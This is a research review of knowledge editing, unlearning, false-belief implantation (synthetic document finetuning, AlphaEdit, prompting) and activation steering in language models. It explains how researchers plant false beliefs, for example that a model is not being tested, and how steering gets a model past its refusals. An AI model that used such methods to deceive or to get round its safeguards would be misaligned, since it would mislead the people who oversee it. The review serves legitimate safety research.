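Meng and colleagues also took ROME's success as support for the tracing result. When they tried the edit at every layer and token position, it generalized best at the last token of the subject, with a peak at layer 18, near the tracing peak at layer 15. This is the main evidence for assuming that a fact should be edited at the layer where tracing finds it. But both curves are averages over many facts, so they can peak at similar layers even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help edit it. They also conjectured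 that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact, which would make the exact layer unimportant.

### Testing the link fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested the assumption on individual facts. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts from CounterFact that the model already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and the success of a ROME edit at the same layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise, which they call the rewrite score. An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5.

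The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. If tracing located the right place to edit, the correlation should have been clearly positive. Many facts had their largest tracing effects at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layers 4 to 9 changed them without difficulty.

Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explains. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points to what the choice of layer explained.

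That figure makes tracing look slightly worse than it should, because ROME's rewrite scores left little variation to explain. The average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits there. The other editing methods in the study are a better test. They were MEMIT, which spreads the update over several layers, and finetuning one or five layers with a limit on how far each weight may move.

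Replacing a fact might also be the wrong task for tracing, since knowing where a fact is could matter more for erasing or strengthening it. Hase and colleagues therefore added four variants, which come progressively closer to what tracing itself does. For a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, the five tasks were:

| Task | Input | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Normal prompt | Make "Sweden" more likely |
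| Tracing reversal | Normal prompt | Make the answer from the corrupted run more likely |
| Fact erasure | Normal prompt | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal prompt | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Prompt with noise on the subject | Make "Spain" more likely |

Across all tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Although much of the variance remained unexplained, tracing never added more than 3.2 points. The link was clearest when finetuning was used for fact forcing, where tracing added about 3 points, a small but statistically significant amount. However, fact forcing has little practical use, because nobody needs a model to answer correctly when its input is full of noise. Even for this task, a researcher would do better to always edit an early-to-middle layer than to follow the tracing result.

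The finding held on a second dataset, in GPT-2 XL, with other measures of edit success, and with a localization method that sets activations to zero. The tests used short English prompts about simple facts and models of at most 6 billion parameters, and Hase and colleagues warn against assuming that the finding extends to other kinds of knowledge or to larger models.

Hase et al. (2023) think causal tracing still has some use. It helped to show that MLP activations at the last token of the subject matter for recalling facts, and ROME does work better on average when it targets that token, though they point out that even this evidence consists of averages. They think tracing shows where a running model carries information about a fact, but not where an edit would best change the answer. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to, so an edit at one layer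 can override what the model has gathered at others.

### Edits through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, worked out how such an override could happen. They studied activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that copies whole activations. Makelov and colleagues copied only the component along a single direction v of length 1. If a and b are the activations on the two prompts, patching from a into b gives b + (v·a − v·b)v.

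Such a patch can change the answer even when the model does not use v to represent the fact. They illustrate this with a small linear network. From an input x, it computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output is therefore always x, and all of it comes through the third value. The first value is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output if it were not always zero.

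If v lies halfway between the first two directions, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, then patching along it from an input of 3 into an input of 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, as if the patch had replaced the input. But the patch left the third value unchanged, and that is the only value the network normally uses. Because v combines the first two directions, the difference between the inputs along the disconnected direction activated the dormant one.

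A transformer's MLPs have enough disconnected dimensions for this to happen. In GPT-2 Small, the second matrix of each MLP maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of its input dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues found the effect in a task where a sentence mentions Mary and John and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model should continue with "Mary". They trained a direction in an MLP that earlier research had found to play no significant part in the task, and patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the figure fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference. They could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the existence of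 such a direction is very weak evidence about what the MLP had learned.

The same pattern appeared for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching activations along one direction could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome", but the effect disappeared when the part of the direction disconnected from the model's output was removed.

Every such patch has a matching ROME weight edit. Suppose the patch changes the MLP's output at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". If k\* is the unpatched input to the MLP's second matrix and v\* is the patched output, the ROME formula gives a rank-1 edit that makes exactly the same change at that token. Unlike the patch, the edit also acts at every other token, but Makelov and colleagues found that this had a negligible effect on the predictions.

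They also did the reverse, approximating actual ROME edits with one-dimensional changes to the activations, using a slightly more general operation than patching. At layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the approximations closely matched the edits in rewrite score and in how much they disturbed the model overall. Without the disconnected part, every rewrite score was below 0.001.

An edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact because the residual stream carries information about the subject past many layers. The activations inside almost any MLP along the way differ between the Space Needle and other landmarks, and can serve as a key. The MLP's second matrix can write in any direction of the stream, including the one that later layers read as "Paris", which can serve as the value. ROME only has to change the matrix so that the key produces the value. The MLP need not have contributed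 to "Seattle" before the edit, and what other layers contribute to that answer can be too weak to outweigh the new signal.

Makelov and colleagues don't count this against ROME as an editing method, since an edit is supposed to change the model. The mistake is to infer from an edit's success that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Their experiments show that ROME can work this way, but not that every successful edit does. They also did not test whether other facts that depend on the edited one changed accordingly, which matters for judging how deeply a model believes an edited fact.

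### Choosing an editing layer since 2023

Newer studies of editing have mostly found that the choice of layer matters and that tracing is a mediocre way to make it. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing all facts at the one layer that works best on average, using GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. The single layer was nearly as good in most cases. On their hardest dataset, WikiBio, it reached a rewrite accuracy of 82.6% in GPT-2 XL, compared with 89.0% when each fact was edited at its own best layer and 68.9% at the layer chosen by tracing. In Gemma3-12B, the three figures were 85.4%, 93.0% and 68.2%.

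The best layer to edit differed between models but hardly between datasets, so a researcher can find it by trying edits on a small sample. Datta and colleagues also propose a shortcut that compares the gradients for the old and new answers at each layer. Averaged over datasets and editing methods on GPT-2 XL, the shortcut beat tracing by only about 2% on their overall score. Tracing was still better than picking a layer at random, but it sometimes took as long as trying an edit at every layer, and in those cases there is little reason to use it.

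How well tracing predicts where edits will succeed also seems to depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across the layers of LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits still worked well in later layers where tracing effects had declined. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream is not peculiar to tracing. These are again comparisons between layers, so the 0.98 correlation does not show that tracing a particular fact would help to edit it.

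Some researchers skip the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applies ROME at the default layer of a software toolkit. Such defaults may still be partly based on tracing, since the choice of layer 6 for GPT-J came from averaged tracing results.

### Localization and unlearning

The evidence is more divided for unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a trained model. A developer who unlearns dangerous or private information needs it to stay gone, even if someone trains the model further. An edit at another layer could override a fact and pass every test of the model's answers while leaving the original knowledge in place.

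Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localization does help if it targets the components that look up a fact. They suspected that causal tracing, which measures effects on the final answer, favours components that extract the fact instead. To find the lookup stage for facts about athletes, they trained probes at each layer to predict an athlete's sport and selected the MLPs where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then finetuned only those MLPs so that the model gave a wrong sport. To test whether the old knowledge was gone, they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and asked about the other half. Retraining recovered about 20% of the lost accuracy, compared with up to 63% when they had chosen the components by causal tracing. Only this task supports the relearning comparison, because in the others relearning was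 too easy or too hard whichever components they had edited.

We don't know in advance where an ordinary model stores its knowledge, so two later studies planted knowledge in known places. Their results differ. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, trained facts about fictitious authors into a random 10% of the columns of the MLPs' second matrices, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They then unlearned those facts by changing either the same columns or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods, changing the columns where the facts were planted did not give a significantly better balance between forgetting the target facts and keeping the rest. In a separate test on models without planted locations, three existing localization methods did worse than random selection.

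Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, planted the personal details of invented people in chosen individual weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They scored each unlearning method by how well its changes distinguished the storage weights from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored only 0.515, yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that knew the storage weights and scored 0.915. But when they finetuned the models on other people's details and then asked for the forgotten addresses up to 200 times, the oracle leaked the fewest. For phone numbers and driver's licences, the best existing method resisted this attack as well as the oracle did.

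These results don't strictly contradict each other. Lee and colleagues measured what models forgot and retained straight after unlearning, while Boglioni and colleagues also measured what came back, and precise location may matter only for what comes back. Lee and colleagues held the training objective constant, but the oracle used a different objective from the methods it was compared with, so part of its advantage may have nothing to do with location. Both studies also deliberately confined the knowledge to selected weights, and ordinary pretraining may spread it much more widely.

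Researchers still build on localization. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) uses it to remove hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Four localization runs for each model and subject gave similar but not identical rankings of components. Some rankings for different subjects were also correlated, so the method does not seem to isolate a separate store of knowledge for each subject.

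A developer who only wants to change an answer can choose where to edit better by testing edits at each layer on a small sample than by using causal tracing. It is still unknown whether localization makes unlearning last. A fair test would apply the same unlearning objective to the weights that truly store the knowledge and to a random set of weights of the same size, then try to retrain the knowledge in both models.

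## Implanting false facts by prompting, direct editing and finetuning

A ROME-style edit can make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris. A researcher could get the same answer by asserting it in the prompt or by finetuning the model on documents that repeat it. Stating the false fact may not mean the same thing in all three cases. This matters for safety research, where a researcher may want to see how a model behaves when it takes it as true that nobody is testing it. A model that repeats the claim without acting on it would be useless for this.

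In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues compare prompting, direct editing and finetuning by belief depth, which is how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They measure generality (whether the model uses the fact in related tasks), robustness (whether the model still affirms the fact under scrutiny and argument) and internal representation (whether the activations resemble those for true statements). "Belief" here is shorthand for doing well on these measures.

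### The facts and the methods

The main experiments implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model. The facts fall into four classes of plausibility.

| Class | Number | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
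| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf league in 2022 | News in the training data |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing in the training data |

One of the egregious facts is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. It comes with other bad advice, such as using frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. Every fact has a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the fact is true.

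For prompting, Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation), each meant to be as convincing as possible, and used the one that worked best.

For direct editing, Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME but protects other knowledge more strictly. It allows only updates Δ to a weight matrix for which ΔK₀ is approximately zero, where the columns of K₀ are keys from ordinary text. After an edit, the matrix therefore returns nearly the same values for those keys as before. For example, if keys have two entries and ordinary text uses only the first, an edit for the key (1, 1) can act only through the second, so the output for (1, 0) doesn't change. Slocum and colleagues estimated the ordinary keys from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

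Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) used a rank-64 LoRA adapter trained on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document opened with a fixed marker that the model was not trained to produce. The web pages and the marker keep the model from bringing up cakes in unrelated conversations.

### Cakes at 450°F

The tests of generality give the model tasks where the fact matters but isn't mentioned. For example, a model with the cake fact has to write code for a smart oven, describe a commercial bakery's temperature-related safety rules, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which Slocum and colleagues explain depends on how long ovens last at their operating temperature. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judges whether each answer fits the false version of the fact or the true one.

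Prompted and SDF models both used the implanted facts widely, though less reliably when the facts were egregious. AlphaEdit mostly failed. On these tests alone, prompting would look about as good as finetuning, and it takes far less compute.

One set of published transcripts suggests a difference between SDF and prompting that the scores may not capture. The implanted fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, a discovery that had supposedly created demand for courses combining psychology and finance. Asked to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of such courses in the northeastern United States, the SDF model based its answer on the discovery and arrived at $66 million, including some research income. The prompted model mentioned the discovery but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the AlphaEdit model, which did not mention it. This is only one example,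 but it shows that a model can mention a fact without the fact affecting its answer much.

The scoring rules also affect the measured rates. On questions about causal implications, an answer that mentions neither the true nor the false version counts as agreeing with the truth, but on estimates, the judge marks such an answer as ambiguous and the score excludes it. The same rules applied to every method, so the ranking of methods is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

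The robustness tests show a much clearer difference between prompting and SDF. In one, a system prompt warns the model that it was just finetuned on something false and tells it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model has to find what is wrong with a text that asserts the false fact. In a third, a second model argues against the false fact over four turns of conversation.

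Under this pressure, prompted models often stopped asserting the false fact, while SDF models mostly continued to assert it. For example, Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections in August 2022, but in the implanted version it passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning, the prompted model answered that voters had rejected the amendment, while the SDF model still answered that it had passed. The AlphaEdit model also gave the true answer, probably because the edit had never successfully implanted the false one.

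SDF was least effective at implanting egregiously false facts. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Either kind of test alone would have given a misleading picture of the model.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts, including that cakes should be baked at 450°F, in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They tried four ways of lengthening its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, and none consistently weakened the implanted facts. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake at 350°F but still ended at 450°F. The model switched between the implanted fact and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

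Contrary evidence had a larger effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned the true account, SDF models often accepted it. But a search that returned the false account swayed the unmodified model about as much, so the result reflects how readily models accept search results more than any special weakness of SDF. This tendency is still a problem for anyone who wants to implant a fact in an agent with web access.

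For the third measure, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on the activations for 200 ordinary true and false statements. They offered the model a choice such as 350°F or 450°F and applied the probe to each answer. The implant succeeds if the probe labels 450°F true and 350°F false. Prompting and SDF both often succeeded, except with the most egregious facts. A standard truth probe therefore cannot show whether the model will keep asserting an implanted fact when questioned.

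Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe on data that included implanted facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 more facts that they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The probe recognized most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed only SDF facts, including all those dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it. It recognized the facts that were as implausible as the cake one.

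A model may believe an implanted fact even if a probe can pick it out. The synthetic documents use words like "surprising" far more often than web text does, and the probe seems to have partly detected how normal or unusual a statement is. The true implanted facts were included to control for such clues, but they may not control for all of them.

### Belief and role-play

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that current measures cannot distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief. It suggests testing harmful beliefs, since a model may refuse to role-play those.

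In a related test, Slocum and colleagues told the unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true, and it scored well on ordinary questions. But in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, it abandoned the fact much more often than the SDF models did, at least for subtle facts and those from before the cutoff. This is good evidence that SDF does more than an instruction to pretend, though it doesn't rule out that the SDF models are role-playing and continue to do so even when the stakes are high.

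*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether SDF has implanted a belief requires much the same methods as checking whether an ordinary model holds one. So even though the researcher chose the fact, SDF doesn't provide an independent ground truth about what the model believes.

### Separating the data from the geometry

SDF and AlphaEdit differed in almost every respect, so we can't conclude from their results that finetuning implants beliefs and direct editing doesn't. SDF trained a LoRA adapter on about 20 million tokens of synthetic text, while AlphaEdit changed a single MLP layer to fit a list of short sentences. A cleaner comparison would train the adapter on AlphaEdit's sentences, and train the one matrix AlphaEdit changed on SDF's 40,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues ran neither experiment, but they did vary each method, which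 narrows down the possible explanations for the difference in results.

Low rank is probably not the main obstacle. A rank-1 LoRA adapter did much worse than the rank-64 one after one pass through the documents, but it worked well after ten. But a rank-1 adapter can act on many matrices at once, so this does not show that changing one layer would be enough.

The variety of the training documents strongly affects how well an implanted fact generalizes. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. At the least varied extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on tests of generality. All the models were finetuned with LoRA, so the difference must come from the data.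 Lack of variety doesn't explain why AlphaEdit also failed on direct questions, because training on paraphrases was enough for those.

The number of unique documents also matters, mainly for facts that are hard to implant. One egregious false fact was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment that makes code reviewers skip what follows. Cutting the number of unique documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the amount of training held constant, lowered belief in it from 80% to 50% on open-ended questions. Such cuts had little effect on belief in more plausible facts.

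Finetuning a model to state something false, even thousands of times, can leave its ordinary answers unchanged if the training data frames the statement as pretence. Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations whose system prompt identified the facts as false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once the prompt was removed, the models no longer asserted the facts. The researchers also tried opening every training document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to instil a falsehood, but this weakened belief only in egregious false facts.

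AlphaEdit was at a particular disadvantage because it needs a compact subject and a compact object to replace, as in "The optimal temperature for cake baking is 350F", where 450F replaces 350F. Slocum and colleagues had to split each universe context into single clauses and rewrite each clause in this form. A short rewrite such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment. In a rewrite long enough to identify it, the activation that serves as the key carries information about the whole phrase, and the edit attaches the new value to that activation. Giving AlphaEdit more rewrites of each claim didn't consistently improve the results.

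They also chose the layer to edit by causal tracing. Datta and colleagues found in their tests that layers chosen this way were well short of the best, so a better layer might have helped. AlphaEdit failed to implant the stories when they were cut into sentences and the edit was made at a traced layer, but other changes to a single matrix might still work.

Two other ways of prompting, adding 20 example exchanges and pasting in the whole universe context, were less effective than the best of the 20 prompts. Combining that prompt with SDF did not reliably help, and for egregious facts it made belief significantly weaker, perhaps because putting a strange claim in the prompt leads the model to question it.

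A more recent experiment combines prompting and finetuning. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger finetuned one model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about false facts, with each document's fact stated in a special field of the prompt before it. They then tested the model by putting new facts in that field. Their score counts only responses that act on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the score rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

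The original model often accepted a fact in the prompt but almost always said that the fact came from there. Slocum and colleagues' scoring instructions don't penalize this, which partly explains why prompting looks so much better in their generality tests. After Sutradhar and Roger's training, the model treated facts in the same kind of prompt more like its own knowledge. The claim that prompting produces shallow belief is therefore partly about how ordinary chat models have learned to treat prompts, which training can change.

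It didn't fully close the gap. Models given SDF on one particular fact held on to that fact better when a user pushed back. A further round of reinforcement learning narrowed the difference, but it rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. As Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge, this may have taught the model to stop citing its source without deepening the belief. Their test facts also came from the same generator as most of the training facts, and belief was lower on facts from two public datasets.

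SDF on a single fact has harmful side effects that these scores don't measure. Sutradhar and Roger found that it made models worse at telling real entities from invented ones, while their method preserved most of this ability. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) also lists damage to capabilities and less coherent preferences among SDF's known problems.

### What editing benchmarks reward

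AlphaEdit failed even though it usually succeeds more than 90% of the time on standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly check whether the model completes a prompt with the new answer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can pass this check and still handle the new fact inconsistently. In one example, an edit changes an actress's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it also tends to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

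They used nine methods to make 2,000 edits per dataset, in batches of 100. The results for AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B show how often the model produced the new answer to each kind of prompt.

| Dataset | Normal prompt | Negated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4% | 4.2% |

The first three rows are strong evidence that many edits tie the subject's name to a word regardless of what the sentence asserts. Liu and colleagues go too far in describing the results as a complete collapse of all nine methods on all four datasets, because on Wiki-CounterFact the edited model rarely gave the new answer to a negated prompt. But even that dataset shows part of the problem. In a second experiment, they edited the model with negated statements and tested it on positive ones. On Wiki-CounterFact, it then gave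 the denied answer 36.2% of the time.

Their other test asks the edited model whether a statement of the new fact is true or false. On Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 86.0% of normal Multi-CounterFact prompts, but the edited model called only 31.2% of the statements true, even though "true" was always the right answer. Slocum and colleagues found something similar, but this test used the single-sentence facts that direct editing was designed for. So cutting up long stories can't be the whole reason for AlphaEdit's poor results.

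The way evaluators collect answers can also inflate success. In teacher forcing, a common procedure, the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer and checks only whether the model predicts the next one. The model doesn't get those tokens when it answers a user's question. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual editing evaluation with realistic question answering, and every method it tested did significantly worse on the latter. The decline appeared on older benchmarks as well as on new real-world questions, so harder questions can't be the only cause.

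### Finetuning as an editing method

In model editing, researchers have long treated ordinary finetuning as a weak baseline that overfits and makes the model forget other things. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this reputation to the training procedure. Earlier researchers trained the model on one fact until it had memorized it, then moved on to the next and never returned, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. In a run with 1,000 facts, success on the first fifth had fallen to 51% by the end, compared with 96% on the last fifth.

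Standard finetuning goes through the whole dataset several times instead. When Yang and colleagues changed only this, FT-M's success rate with Llama-3-8B on the ZsRE dataset rose from 75.3% to 99.7%, and that of AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, rose from 3.8% to 90.5%. Two other finetuning methods stayed close to zero, one because it trained on only the last token of each answer and the other because it restricted the trainable weights too tightly. The earlier poor results for finetuning as an editing method were therefore largely due to the training schedule.

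Yang and colleagues also finetuned each of 160 locations in Llama-3-8B separately, and nearly all of them gave almost perfect success on the edited questions. Since finetuning a single matrix can make a model state a new fact, this weakens the idea that AlphaEdit does poorly simply because it changes so little of the network. Finetuning several layers or all the weights worked poorly in these experiments and damaged general abilities. SDF uses far more varied text, so this last result may not apply to it.

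*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that later finetuning usually weakened edits made with methods such as MEMIT, and that the size of the loss differed between full finetuning and LoRA. In one of the exceptions, full finetuning on unrelated data raised the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL by 3.37 percentage points. These results concern direct edits, so they can't show how long a fact implanted by SDF would survive.

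Yang and colleagues measured success on the edited questions, on paraphrases and on tests of general ability. A model could do well on all three and still complete a negated sentence with the new answer, or abandon the fact after one challenge. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, finetuning on paraphrases also produced good direct answers without much generality. Testing whether properly run finetuning beats AlphaEdit at implanting beliefs, rather than just changing answers, would require giving both methods the same short facts and testing the results with negation, indirect tasks and debate.

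## Prompting and activation steering

Neither prompting nor activation steering changes a trained model's weights, so comparing them avoids the differences in training that made SDF and AlphaEdit hard to compare. Anyone who can type to a model can prompt it, but steering requires control over the software that runs it. Researchers often steer a model past its refusals and take this as a sign that its safety training is fragile. Whether that should worry a company whose customers can only prompt its model depends on how well steering results carry over to prompting.

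### Examples and steering as shifts in one belief

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose that prompting with examples and steering both change how strongly a model believes that a concept applies, for instance that it is playing a psychopath. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various things, and measured the probability it gave to the answer that fitted the persona. Before each question they placed up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant had answered in character. They also added a steering vector for the persona at one layer, varying its strength.

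Their model of the results is

log odds = am + b + γN¹⁻ᵅ,

where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a probability p, m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. The form comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the evidence by a factor for how well the evidence fits. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. The constant b is the model's starting belief. Each example adds evidence, but with diminishing returns, hence the exponent below 1. The steering term relies on the linear representation hypothesis. If the model reads the concept off an activation through its dot product with a direction d, then adding md raises the result by m‖d‖² whatever the input is. Steering therefore acts like a change in the starting belief.

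For example, let a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, 16 examples give log odds of −6 + 4 = −2, or a probability of 12%. With 36 examples the probability is 50%, and with 64 it is 88%. Steering at m = 1 adds 2 to the log odds, so the model reaches 50% after only 16 examples. The equation predicts that the probability follows an S-shaped (sigmoidal) curve as either m or N¹⁻ᵅ increases, so a small change near the crossover point can alter the model's behaviour abruptly.

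To test this, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the constants at some steering strengths and predicted the model's answers at the others. Across five personas, the average correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the crossover points. The equation also worked well for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, and for a task in which the model had to learn swapped labels for positive and negative sentences. For personas that were already natural for the model, the correlation fell to 0.87.

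The equation fits impressively well, but most of the held-out strengths lay between strengths used in the fitting, and another S-shaped curve might have fit about as well. The results are good evidence that examples and steering add up on a log-odds scale, but weaker evidence that the model performs anything like Bayesian inference. The equation also fails at large steering strengths, where answers drifted towards 50:50 even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini. The study tested only one way of making steering vectors and, apart from the sentiment task, only yes-or-no questions.

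Within its range, the equation puts steering and prompting on a common scale, which comparisons between interventions usually lack. A researcher who has fitted it can convert a steering strength into a number of examples, and so predict how long a prompt would need to be to have the same effect. The conversion applies to prompts made of examples, but not to a cleverly worded instruction.

### An instruction written as a weight change

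Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, connect the two methods from inside the network. They start from an exact result that Dherin had proved earlier with others. When a transformer block processes a token, an instruction earlier in the prompt affects that token only through attention. Suppose attention gives the MLP the vector a without the instruction and a + δ with it. To get the same effect without the instruction, replace the MLP's first matrix W by

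W + Wδaᵀ/‖a‖².

Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², multiplying a by this matrix gives Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ), the same result W gives with the instruction in the prompt. With the instruction, the residual stream also carries δ past the MLP, and adding δ to the block's last bias reproduces that effect.

The match is exact for one token only. Both a and δ change from token to token, so an instruction corresponds to a different weight change at each position. Mazzawi and colleagues look for one change that does reasonably well everywhere. For the bias, least squares gives the average of the δs, which is how researchers usually make steering vectors. For the matrix it gives

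(ΣWδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σaᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹,

a sum of rank-1 updates, much like those of direct editing.

This only partly explains why averaged steering vectors work, although Mazzawi and colleagues present it as an explanation. The average is a good substitute for δ only if δ varies little, and only experiments can show whether it does.

They ran such experiments on Gemma 3 1B, writing an instruction into the weights and then testing the model without it.

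| Task | With the instruction | With changed weights instead |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| French to English | 97.4% correct | 92.7% correct |
| Country to capital | 79.0% correct | 47.6% correct |
| Recalling 32 invented word pairs | 100% correct | 91% correct |
| Rewriting toxic comments | 6.7% still toxic | 6.2% still toxic |

On the toxic comments, the changed model removed toxicity as well as the prompted one did, but its rewrites were less similar to the reference versions (62.2 against 68.1 on a standard measure), so one score isn't enough to compare the two methods. On the invented word pairs, the changed model also did considerably worse when the question had a different format from the one used to compute the change. A fixed change can thus replace many instructions on inputs like those used to compute it, but it is less flexible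 than a prompt.

### Steered states that no prompt produces

Turning steering into a prompt is harder. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, steering almost always produces activations that no prompt can produce exactly. "Non-surjective" means that the map from prompts to activations doesn't reach every possible activation.

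The basic argument is that a model has a finite number of possible prompts, because its vocabulary and context window are finite. Each prompt produces a single point in a continuous space, so nearly all of the space is empty. Suppose activations had one dimension and the only three prompts put them at 0, 1 and 2.5. A shift of 0.7 moves them to 0.7, 1.7 and 3.2, none of which any prompt produces. A shift of exactly 1 would move 0 onto 1, but a shift drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 1.

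Researchers compute steering vectors from the model's own activations rather than drawing them at random, so a steered activation might match a prompted one because of how the vector was built. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They construct one setting of the weights where the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first case. They also prove that a vector chosen to match a prompted activation at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

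The proof assumes smooth nonlinear functions in the MLPs, weights initialized from a continuous random distribution, and finitely many training steps. It treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. It also assumes that within each of the two sets of prompts used to compute the steering vector, no position holds the same token in every prompt. Taken literally, this excludes ordinary chat prompts, which all begin with the same markers. The proof seems to need only a weaker condition, so the conclusion probably still holds.

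A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns exact equality. It applies even to a steering vector of length 0.000001, which would almost never change a word of the output. A prompt could produce an activation extremely close to a steered one without matching it, and the model would then behave almost identically. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work, so the distances in their experiments matter more than the theorem for questions about behaviour.

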